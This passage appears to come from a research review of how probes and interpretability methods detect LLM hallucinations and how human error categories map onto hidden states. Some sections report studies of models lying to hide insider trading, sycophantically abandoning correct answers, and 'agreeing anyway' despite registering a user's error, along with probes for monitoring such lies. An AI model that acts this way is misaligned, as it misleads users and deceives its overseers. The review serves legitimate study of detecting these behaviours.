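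The probes struggle because, in the middle and upper layers, the last-token hidden states of associated hallucinations overlap with those of correct answers. The states of unassociated hallucinations form a separate group. The silhouette coefficient measures this separation, and is near 1 when two groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. For LLaMA-3-8B, it was 0.40 between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, but 0.002 between associated hallucinations and correct answers. By this measure, some errors resemble correct answers more than they resemble other errors. A human-centred taxonomy would class the wrong cities for Obama and Brenda Johnston together as factual errors, separate from the correct answer about Obama.

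Refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it would get wrong, had the same problem. After training on unassociated hallucinations, LLaMA-3-8B refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, but after training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new associated ones.

In the same experiment, the model trained to refuse unassociated hallucinations also refused 28% of the prompts that led to associated ones and 29.5% of the prompts that it had answered correctly. It had learned to treat associated hallucinations almost exactly like correct answers. Losing so many correct answers is also a considerable drawback of the training.

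Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. However, the last-token probe scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), while answer probability and subject popularity were no better than chance, so the hidden states must contain some information about correctness that these two signals lack, though too little for a dependable detector. Tan and colleagues obtained higher scores, 0.75 to 0.86, for errors that a model repeats every time, so the limit on detection may also depend on the questions and on how researchers select the hard errors.

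Associated hallucinations are more common for popular subjects, which users are more likely to ask about. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so almost 30% of the errors were associated hallucinations, which detectors tend to miss.

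### How much follows from the labels

Associated hallucinations resemble correct answers partly because of how they are labelled. An error counts as associated only if it depends on attention to the subject more than the average correct answer does, so finding afterwards that attention to the subject matters for these errors adds nothing, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge.

Setting the threshold at the average is also debatable. Many correct answers must fall below it, yet they stay grouped with the other correct answers, while errors with the same divergence count as unassociated. An unassociated hallucination just under the threshold may depend on its subject more than many correct answers do. Lowering the threshold so that 90% of correct answers exceed it would make more errors count as associated and would probably change the detection scores for both categories.

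As an independent check, Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the hidden states of the subject's tokens and, separately, those of the last token, one layer at a time. Both interventions strongly affected the output for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but had much less effect for unassociated hallucinations.

Corrupting the subject's hidden states is only partly independent of the labels. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the corruption can affect the answer only through attention. An error that changes when the model can't attend to the subject will therefore usually also change when the subject's hidden states are corrupted. The last-token intervention avoids this overlap because it disturbs the position where the model forms its answer, without changing the subject's hidden states.

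Even the last-token result may partly reflect confidence. The model spreads its probability widely for unassociated hallucinations and concentrates it for the other two groups. A concentrated distribution can change more. In the invented example above, the probability of "Chicago" could fall by 0.8, but that of "Portland" could fall by only 0.2. The divergence test may therefore select confident errors as well as errors that depend on the subject. Comparing the two kinds at equal confidence would show whether dependence on the subject matters apart from confidence.

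The evidence from popularity doesn't rely on any intervention. Page views come from outside the model, and nothing in the labelling procedure would make associated hallucinations concentrate among famous people unless the labels reflected something about what the model had learned. The strength of the subject's representation gives similar support. The subject's hidden states were about as large in associated hallucinations as in correct answers, while in unassociated hallucinations they were about 5% smaller in the middle layers.

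The popularity results also suggest that few of the errors labelled "associated" come from the subject's name alone. A large divergence shows that the output depends on the name, but not that the training text linked the subject with the wrong answer. For example, a model asked for the father of someone with an Italian name might answer with an Italian first name. Hiding the subject would change that answer, so the error could count as associated even if the training text contained nothing about the person. If many associated errors were of this kind, associated errors should be common in answers about obscure people, but they made up only 1% of those answers.

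### Setting the strength of an association

Researchers can also avoid circular labels by creating the associations themselves. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small models on text describing half of these people and varied only ρ.

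At ρ = 0, some detectors worked well. As ρ rose towards 0.9, all the detectors they tested became much worse, including linear probes of hidden states. The same happened when they taught the facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with strong associations also declined fewer questions about unknown people after refusal tuning. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

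This agrees with what Cheang and colleagues found, but doesn't use attention to label anything. The comparison isn't exact. If unknown people follow the same rule at ρ = 0.9, guessing from the surname will be right at least nine times in ten, so a confident answer is less unreasonable than in the Obama example. The experiment shows that a strong statistical pattern makes guesses hard to distinguish from memories, and only some of those guesses are false.

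For existing models, Wang and colleagues estimated association strength from how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. With GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, detection steadily worsened as this overlap increased. In the group with the highest overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, whose hidden states they did not probe, self-rated confidence and consistency across repeated answers both rose with overlap. But these averages seem to include correct answers, so they don't show how confident the models were when wrong.

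In both sets of experiments, detection declined gradually as associations grew stronger. This suggests a continuous scale of association strength, which Cheang and colleagues divided at one point, more than two separate kinds of error. The labels can still be useful, as a diagnosis of high blood pressure is, but the boundary between them may not correspond to anything in the model.

### Question-anchored and answer-anchored signals

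*Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, which Luo and colleagues published in January 2026, uses similar interventions for a different purpose, to find where a probe's signal of truthfulness comes from. They tested 12 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. The interventions can change the probe's prediction of whether the model's answer is true, but they don't change the answer itself.

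The researchers first measured how strongly the probe's output depends on attention from the answer to the key words of the question. On both datasets for which they show these measurements, the values formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. These clusters are better evidence for two groups than a threshold alone would be, because they appeared before any labelling.

They then used attention knockout to give each case one of two labels:

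- The signal is question-anchored if the probe's verdict flips, from "correct" to "wrong" or the reverse.
- The signal is answer-anchored if the verdict stays the same.

For the question about the capital of South Carolina, the signal is question-anchored if the probe classifies "Columbia" differently when information from "South Carolina" and "capital" cannot reach the answer.

The labels depend on the probe's yes-or-no prediction, so they also depend on how close its initial estimate was to the cutoff. If the probe's estimate that an answer is correct falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the prediction flips and the case is labelled question-anchored. A fall from 0.99 to 0.55 is more than four times as large but leaves the prediction unchanged, so the case is labelled answer-anchored.

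Luo and colleagues used only originally correct answers in the token-patching test, where question-anchored verdicts flipped much more often. Replacing the subject of the question should make such an answer wrong, so a good probe's verdict should flip.

The answer-only test deletes the question and runs the model on its own answer. The probe's estimates changed substantially for question-anchored cases and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones, so the answer-anchored signal must come from the answer's text. That text can still reveal the question. The sample answer about Columbia mentions the South Carolina State House, so the state's name remains after the question is deleted.

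In question-anchored cases, the models were more accurate and less likely to respond that they couldn't answer, and the questions involved more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues infer that the question-anchored signal dominates when a model has the relevant knowledge, and the answer-anchored signal when it doesn't.

The labelling itself could produce some of this link. Suppose a probe judges 60 of 100 answers correct, and blocking attention makes it judge all 100 wrong. The 60 answers whose verdict changed would be labelled question-anchored, and they would be more accurate simply because the probe is usually right. Comparing the two groups among answers the probe first judged correct, and separately among those it first judged wrong, would test this explanation. The patching results are partial evidence against it, because they show a difference even among correct answers.

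These categories describe how a probe's signal arises rather than types of error. Correct answers receive the same two labels, and a probe at another layer could give the same answer a different label. Question-anchored signals may overlap with associated hallucinations, since both involve the question's subject and are more common for popular subjects. To find out, a study would have to test the same errors for both a change in the probe's prediction, which determines whether a signal is question-anchored, and a change in the model's output, which determines whether a hallucination is associated.

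The distinction improves detection. A second probe predicted the label from unmodified hidden states, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 for the three models in the main results. Luo and colleagues used its prediction to weight two specialised probes, one for each kind of signal. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions. Combining two ordinary probes gave only 0.891 and 0.712, so most of the improvement came from treating the two signals separately.

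## How far human categories match internal representations

To test Orgad and colleagues' claim about mismatch, researchers can take a human category, such as factual errors, and look for an internal pattern common to its members. The pattern may be a direction in the hidden states that a probe can read, or a set of attention heads that respond in the same way. There are four possible outcomes:

- Match: one pattern marks the errors in the category and no others.
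- Split: different errors in the category have different patterns.
- Sharing: the category has the same pattern as another category.
- None found: the methods tried so far detect no pattern.

A category can have more than one of these outcomes. Cheang and colleagues, for example, found that some factual errors resembled correct answers internally and the rest did not, so the category was both split and shared.

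An apparent mismatch may also come from the experiment. Two datasets chosen to represent two kinds of error usually differ in other ways, such as answer length, and a probe may learn those differences instead.

### Testing a probe on other datasets

The broadest human category is "wrong answer". If all wrong answers shared an internal pattern, a probe trained on one task should detect errors on another. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ten datasets covering factual questions, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning, logical relations between sentences and the sentiment of film reviews. For each dataset, they found the token and layer that worked best, trained probes at that position on the other datasets, and tested them on the first.

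Each score for Mistral-7b-instruct was the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, scored 0.7. This measure can detect a signal that is reversed on the new dataset, but it can never fall below 0.5, so even a useless probe will usually score slightly above chance. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but that alone is not evidence of a general signal.

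Orgad and colleagues then subtracted from the probes' scores the score of a simpler method that needs no probe. This method uses the model's lowest output score among the exact answer tokens as a measure of confidence. For Mistral-7b-instruct, its AUROC was 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.53 on Winobias. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.85, 0.92 and 0.92, but probes trained on other datasets rarely beat the simpler method. Most of the apparent transfer could therefore come from confidence information already visible in the output.

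Probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills. They transferred among three datasets that test recall of facts, and among three that Orgad and colleagues group under common-sense reasoning. There was also some unexplained transfer from TriviaQA to arithmetic, which worked less well in the other direction. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms instead of a universal one, so in their view the category of wrong answers is split inside the model.

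The subtraction is a useful check, but it doesn't show that the probe and the simple method use the same information, because two detectors can both score 0.75 while failing on different answers. If combining them improved the score, the transferred probe would have to contain information that the simple method lacks.

A probe can also fail to transfer even when there is a common pattern. Suppose the hidden states contain a general signal of error and a stronger signal of how familiar the subject is. Familiarity predicts errors well on trivia questions, so a probe trained on those questions would rely on it heavily. The probe might then fail on film reviews, even though the general signal was present in both tasks.

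### General and specific signals together

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) respond to the strong splitting claim by proposing that a model has some directions that distinguish true from false in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on a single domain may find a mixture of these.

They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true within its fictional world. They also used tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading, and built two new tests of lying:

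- In the sycophancy test, a model first answers a science or mathematics question. It then gets the question again from a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. A lie is a case where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user.
- In the expectation-inverted test, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so Ying and colleagues label it a lie.

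The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes tested on the same kind of data they were trained on always had an AUROC above 0.95, and probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement also worked well on the other four. Of the results considered here, this is the closest to a match between a human category, "false statement", and an internal representation. The language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the statements, so the probes may have detected a quirk of wording shared by the false ones. But the probes also transferred to the ethical statements, which came from an older dataset, so this explanation is less likely.

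The same probes almost completely failed on the two new tests of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score that far below chance means that the probe detected a signal but its predictions were reversed, as one would expect when true statements are labelled as lies. By the measure Orgad and colleagues used, 0.28 would become 0.72 and count as successful transfer. At least part of this mismatch therefore comes from how people defined the category.

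Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. They also cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

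However, a joint probe could succeed even if the model had no common signal of truth. Suppose one number in the hidden state differs between true and false statements about geography but stays constant for arithmetic, and another number does the reverse. A probe trained on either domain alone would fail on the other, but a probe that added the two numbers would classify both perfectly. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones. Training a probe on all domains but one and testing it on the omitted domain would help to settle this, because a sum of the training domains' signals would not detect a separate signal in the omitted domain.

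**The geometry of the probes.** To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It gives every dimension equal weight, but hidden states vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Differences in the others hardly affect a probe's verdicts. Ying and colleagues therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

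similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*).

Here *a* and *b* are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This similarity predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe with an R² of 0.98, meaning a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation. Ordinary cosine similarity had an R² of only 0.56.

Much of this close fit probably follows from the formula rather than from anything about the model. The similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly always right, so its scores follow the true labels closely, and any other probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores will also do well. The result is still a reason for caution about earlier work, because two probes with a low ordinary cosine similarity may agree on most answers.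 A low value is therefore poor evidence that a model has separate notions of truth.

Ying and colleagues found more direct evidence that general and domain-specific signals coexist. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and trained another on what was left. Repeating this gave five directions that each worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading cases. After removing these five and other directions common to several domains, they could still find directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the rest.

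These last directions transfer poorly partly because the method had already removed whatever worked elsewhere. That removal does not explain their accuracy within their own domain, which shows that each domain has some information of its own. In another test, Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to classify one kind of statement. New probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data but transferred to only some domains. Truth signals therefore seem to overlap in a complicated way rather than divide cleanly into one general signal and a set of separate ones.

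**Steering.** Finally, Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They took 1,024 factual questions, paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, and measured how steering changed

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

In Llama-3.1-8B, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the first change makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and the second makes it about 7% less likely. These small effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the right answer and almost absent when it favoured the wrong one, so steering adjusted the model's confidence without correcting its mistakes.

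Ying and colleagues infer that general directions may suit monitoring a model but not controlling it. They also point out that the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts, while the general direction includes a component related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use general truth signals when it answers.

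Ying and colleagues' reply weakens the argument that failed transfer implies separate mechanisms, but it doesn't overturn Orgad and colleagues' result, which concerned mistakes that models made while trying to answer. Ying and colleagues mostly used statements written by others and lies told by a model that had a better answer available. A model could represent known falsehoods in much the same way across domains and still have no general signal for errors it doesn't recognise as false.

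### Factual errors on two kinds of question

A human-centred taxonomy would class both a popular misconception and a wrong answer to a plain trivia question as factual errors. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, found different internal patterns for the two.

Sun and colleagues began with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each hidden state with a few active features from a large learned set. They grouped features that responded to similar tasks into 270 "parcels" and named each parcel based on the texts that activated it most. Most of the analysis used Gemma2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. They compared truthful and false answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on NQ-Open, which asks direct factual questions.

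| Parcel | TruthfulQA: more active in | NQ-Open: more active in |
|---|---|---|
| Country Identification | False answers | Truthful answers |
| Binary Fact-Check | Truthful answers | Not among the main differences reported |
| Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval | False answers | Not among the main differences reported |
| Real-Name and Role Retrieval | Not among the main differences reported | False answers |

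The first row is the most striking because activity in one parcel went with errors on one dataset and with correct answers on the other. Sun and colleagues interpret the TruthfulQA errors as a failure to check misleading associations and the NQ-Open errors as a failure to coordinate the retrieval of facts. Their account therefore divides factual errors into at least two kinds.

Differences between the datasets could produce this reversal even if there aren't two kinds of failure. TruthfulQA questions are designed to mislead, so an answer that confidently draws on familiar facts about a country is more likely to be wrong. NQ-Open questions often ask for those same facts. The parcel may have the same function in both cases, with only its relation to the correct answer changing. A better test would use questions about the same facts with and without a misleading premise.

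The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The reported probability of seeing such a large difference in the Country Identification parcel on TruthfulQA by chance was 0.0052. If that figure doesn't allow for the number of parcels, about one or two of the 270 should show a difference this unlikely by chance alone. Some of the other differences, including the one in Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval, are far too large to explain this way.

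Sun and colleagues also used the patterns to detect errors on six datasets. The average AUROC was 0.681 for Gemma2-2B and 0.840 for Gemma2-9B-IT, higher than the averages for the methods they compared. Increasing and suppressing the relevant parcels made answers more accurate on three datasets. These results suggest that the parcels contain useful information about errors, but they don't show that misconceptions and failed recall are separate categories inside the model. That would require evidence that a correction designed for one kind of error works less well on the other.

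### Sycophancy and false statements

People usually treat sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth) as a different problem from misjudging a fact. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that the two involve the same attention heads. The main comparison covered twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey compared two sets of prompts in twelve models. In one set, a user proposed an answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. The other set asked the model whether a statement was true or false. For each set, Pandey measured how much each attention head's contribution to the hidden state changed between wrong and correct answers, then listed the heads that changed most, taking roughly the square root of the total number of heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, each list had 72, and 57 were on both lists.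 About one would be expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

Pandey then traced connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B by copying their activity from one run of the model to another. The effects of 275 connections had a correlation of 0.993 between the two tasks. Switching off the shared heads raised this model's rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual judgements barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the model registers the user's error and agrees anyway.

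The overlap is convincing but partly results from how the study defines its categories. The sycophancy comparison contrasts users who are wrong with users who are right, whatever the model replies, and the factual comparison also contrasts wrong answers with right ones. The shared heads are therefore evidence that a model distinguishes wrong answers from right ones in both settings, but not that giving in to a user has the same cause as making a false statement. When Pandey compared sycophancy with instructed lying instead, the overlap was lower in most of the seven models tested, ranging from 25% to 74%.

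The heads' effects are also less consistent across models than the Gemma-2-2B result suggests. In Qwen3-8B, switching off the shared heads reduced agreement with false beliefs by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma-2-2B. Factual accuracy stayed at 50%, but guessing would achieve the same on a balanced set of true-or-false questions, so there was little accuracy to lose. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' activity with its average had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to other heads performing the same function. Other interventions on that model did have an effect.

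Many people would also call it sycophancy when a model agrees with whatever a user thinks about pineapple on pizza. In the five models Pandey tested, the attention heads most involved in agreeing with opinions overlapped far more than chance would predict with those involved in agreeing with false beliefs and in judging facts. But for opinions, the heads wrote in a direction almost unrelated to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. By comparison, the similarity between the directions for sycophancy about false beliefs and factual judgement was 0.43 to 0.81.

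By that measure, sycophancy splits into agreement about facts and agreement about opinions, even though both use some of the same heads. But the comparisons again differ, since the opinion prompts contrast agreeing with disagreeing and the factual ones contrast wrong with right, so different directions are to be expected. Switching off the shared heads also had small effects on opinions, with opposite signs in different models.

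Pandey and Ying and colleagues both studied Llama-3.3-70B, and their results seem to conflict. Pandey found that 51 of the top 72 heads were common to sycophancy and factual judgement. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only 0.62 on sycophantic lies. Pandey points out that the same heads can write different directions for different tasks, so two tasks can share heads without sharing a direction. The studies also define sycophancy cases differently, Ying and colleagues by whether the model abandoned its own answer and Pandey by whether the user was wrong. A model could represent the user's error as it represents other false statements, but represent abandoning its own answer separately.

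Training also affects the two measures differently. Ying and colleagues report a score of 0.74 for Llama-70B before its training as a chat assistant, compared with 0.62 afterwards, so sycophantic lies looked more like other falsehoods at the earlier stage. When Pandey compared two versions of the model with different later training, agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51. A category may therefore match the internal directions of one version of a model better than those of the next, while the heads involved stay largely the same.

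### Conflicts with the source and errors of knowledge

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations is one of the oldest in the field, so it is a natural test of whether human categories have internal counterparts. Hajji and colleagues compared detectors on both kinds of error in six open models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters. For extrinsic errors, they used questions about Wikipedia facts and about made-up things. For intrinsic errors, they used passages that contradicted themselves or the facts, and passages that didn't contain the answer.

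Semantic entropy, which compares sampled answers, was the best detector of extrinsic errors but did poorly on intrinsic ones. Methods based on attention did better on the intrinsic errors. They build on RAUQ, an existing method that updates a confidence score at each new token:

confidence = α × probability of the token + (1 − α) × attention × previous confidence.

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. In the original version, "attention" means the attention from the new token to the token just before it. Hajji and colleagues also tried the average attention to all the tokens in the prompt, reasoning that a model that attends little to a passage is probably not basing its answer on it.

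For Qwen-2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves, the AUROC was 0.469 for semantic entropy, 0.709 for the original RAUQ, and 0.722 for both the version based on the prompt and a version that averaged attention over the prompt and the answer so far. The original RAUQ, which does not measure attention to the passage, achieved nearly all the improvement over semantic entropy. These results only weakly support the idea that intrinsic errors come from neglecting the source, but they show that attention contains information that sampling misses.

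The split in the results may also have little to do with the source of the errors. Tan and colleagues found that comparing samples fails to detect an error whenever the model repeats it, and Hajji and colleagues suggest that contradictory passages lead to consistent answers. The detectors may therefore be separating repeated errors from variable ones. Comparing intrinsic and extrinsic errors that are equally consistent would test this.

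Each dataset also represents only one type of error, so a detector can score higher by telling datasets apart. Suppose a model answers 90% of one dataset correctly and 10% of another dataset of the same size. A detector that identified only which dataset a question came from would reach an AUROC of 0.90 on the two combined, even if it couldn't detect errors within either one. Something like this may have affected the attention scores for Mistral-7B. When Hajji and colleagues compared several datasets, the scores were higher for questions that the passage couldn't answer than for those it could, but the difference was less clear within the dataset that contained both.

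In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that their results depended on the dataset. One of their measures was the lookback ratio, the share of a token's attention that goes to earlier tokens. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, the average ratio was higher for faithful summaries than for unfaithful ones. On HaluEval, which they used for factual errors, the averages for right and wrong answers overlapped.

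Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the lookback ratios from individual heads and layers. It detected errors in HaluEval with reasonable accuracy, which suggests that the ratios contain some information about factual errors. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for Llama-2-7B.

| Training data | Tested on CNN/DailyMail | Tested on HaluEval | Tested on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
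| CNN/DailyMail | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| HaluEval | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Averaging had hidden a pattern spread over many heads, perhaps because some rose while others fell. Similarly, the averages overlapped on both datasets, but a classifier trained on hidden states reached an accuracy of 0.76 on HaluEval and 0.74 on CNN/DailyMail. Until researchers have tried other methods, "none found" should therefore be taken to mean only that the method used found none.

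Both classifiers transferred badly between the two datasets, but this may not mean that unfaithful summaries and factual errors have different patterns. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on a fixed cut-off. A model distributes attention differently when it summarises a long article than when it gives a short answer to a question, so every score may shift when the task changes. A classifier could then put nearly all the answers on one side of the cut-off while still ranking them well. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it would show whether the pattern itself had changed. The classifier trained on summaries also did better on Natural Questions than the one trained on HaluEval, even though Natural Questions and HaluEval both test factual answers, so the human distinction doesn't predict which datasets resemble each other.

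### Where each study falls

The results support the claim that human categories of error need not match a model's internal ones. They give much less support to the stronger claim that models have entirely separate mechanisms for different kinds of error, because each apparent split could plausibly come from the dataset, the labels or the probe.

| Study | Human category | Outcome | Other possible explanation |
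|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Wrong answers | Split, mostly by skill | Probes may miss a common signal when trained on one dataset |
| Ying and colleagues | False statements of five kinds | Close to a match | One language model wrote most of the statements |
| Ying and colleagues | Lies, including sycophantic ones | Split, though one probe can detect all of them | One test reverses the labels, and the joint probe may add separate signals together |
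| Sun and colleagues | Factual errors | Split between misconceptions and failed recall | The two datasets ask different kinds of question |
| Pandey | Sycophancy about facts, and false statements | Sharing of attention heads | Both comparisons contrast wrong with right answers |
| Pandey | Sycophancy about facts and about opinions | Split by direction, with some shared heads | The opinion prompts contrast agreement with disagreement |
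| Hajji and colleagues | Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations | Partial match with different detectors | Detectors may respond to how consistent the errors are |
| Wang and colleagues | Unfaithful summaries and factual errors | Apparent split; no pattern for factual errors in the average lookback ratio | Averages hide patterns, and accuracy depends on the cut-off |

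## Why a successful probe does not settle which categories a model has

A probe is trained to predict whatever labels researchers choose. Orgad and colleagues, for example, used behavioural types of error whose boundaries depended on thresholds they had set. A successful probe therefore does not show whether the model groups its errors in the same way, or whether it uses the information the probe detects.

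Even a probe with perfect accuracy can mislead. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have different representations for deductive reasoning, inductive reasoning and abductive reasoning, which looks for the best explanation of some facts. They used one benchmark for each kind, and a linear probe of Qwen3-14B told the three apart with 100% accuracy. But the benchmarks also differed in their sources, number of answer options and response length. When the researchers removed the effects of these differences, accuracy fell to chance.

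They conclude that the probe detected the format of the tasks. That may be right. But if "source" means the benchmark a question came from, source and kind of reasoning coincide exactly, so removing one also removes the other. Separating them would take several benchmarks, in different formats, for each kind of reasoning.

### Three ways for a line of reasoning to fail

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on categories of error. They gave about 36,000 hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before they answer. They divided each written attempt, or trace, into steps of at least 400 tokens.

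To find out whether a wrong trace could still have succeeded after step *t*, they cut it off there and had the model continue from that point *K* times. These continuations are called rollouts. The rollout rate is

*p*ₜ = (rollouts from step *t* that reach the correct answer) / *K*.

*K* was 8 at most steps and 16 at some. The best reachable value at step *t* is the highest rollout rate at that step or any later one they tested. They count a trace as unrecoverable once this value is 0.1 or less, so a single success in 16 rollouts (0.0625) is not enough to make it recoverable. This gives three types of failure:

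- Capability gap: the trace is unrecoverable from the start.
- Near miss: the trace stays recoverable at every tested step but still ends in a wrong answer.
- Single-step failure: the trace starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable at a particular step. (The paper calls this a PIT.)

Here is an invented example with eight rollouts at each tested step.

| Steps completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
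|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout rate | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

This is a single-step failure at step 6. The rollout rate also drops to zero at step 2, but the trace recovers by step 4, so step 2 doesn't count. If every rate had been zero, the trace would have been a capability gap. If one of the last eight rollouts had succeeded, the final rate would have been 0.125 and the trace would have been a near miss.

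The labels are noisy because one rollout can change them. Subhnil and colleagues labelled 815 traces from the smaller model as single-step failures in one collection of rollouts. In another collection, with twice as many rollouts per step, 84 of these traces received a different label, usually "capability gap".

These categories are behavioural. They depend only on how the model's continuations turn out, so its hidden states need not distinguish them.

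### Two probes that rank the failures in opposite orders

Subhnil and colleagues first trained a "confidence probe" to predict whether a trace would end in a correct answer. The probe is a small neural network that reads hidden states from two layers at each step. They count an error as missed if the probe gives a wrong trace at least a 0.5 probability of being correct at the last step. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

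| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces | Missed by the confidence probe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 47% |

The probe results do not by themselves show that near misses look different inside the model and that the other two types look like correct reasoning, because near misses also differ from single-step failures in trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the chance of success at the start. After Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for these four variables, the gap between the two types shrank from about 35 percentage points to about 12. In the smaller model, it shrank from 22 points to 4, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for an effect.

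They then trained a "combined probe" on the same hidden states. For correct traces, it still learned from the final answer. For wrong traces, it learned to predict the rollout rate at each tested step. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the confidence probe scored a random single-step failure above a random near miss 76% of the time (an AUROC of 0.76). The combined probe did so 40% of the time, so it usually scored the near miss higher.

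The reversed order is fairly weak, since 0.40 is not far from chance. A third probe, trained on rollout rates from recoverable traces alone, ranked near misses above single-step failures 91% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues point out that this mostly shows how well the probe fits its training target. By definition, a near miss has a rollout rate above 0.1 at the last tested step and a single-step failure does not, so a probe that learns these rates also learns to separate the two types. The researchers didn't test whether features of the text could separate them as well.

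Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the training target also explains the combined probe's order, but caution that the experiment can't show that the labels alone caused the reversal. The confidence probe could use only the current and earlier steps at each point, while the combined probe could also use later ones. The probes also weighted the steps differently and trained for different lengths of time. They did not train the confidence probe's design on the combined probe's labels, which would have helped isolate the labels' effect.

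Whatever its cause, the reversal makes it hard to infer a model's taxonomy from a probe. A researcher using only the confidence probe might have concluded that the model treats single-step failures as nearly correct, and one using only the combined probe might have concluded the same about near misses. Both orders can be extracted from the same hidden states, and neither result shows which order, if any, affects what the model writes next.

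### How much the hidden states add

A probe's score means little without a baseline that uses no hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues built one from eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks or retracts its work, where the answer appears and how long the sentences are. The confidence probe detected the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the text features. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was below 0.05, the smallest advantage they had decided in advance to count.

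The result also depended on how well the baseline used the text. The score of 0.77 came from a method that can combine features in complicated ways. A linear model with the same eleven features scored 0.74, and the probe would have passed the test against that baseline. A large advantage over a text baseline may therefore mean only that the baseline was weak.

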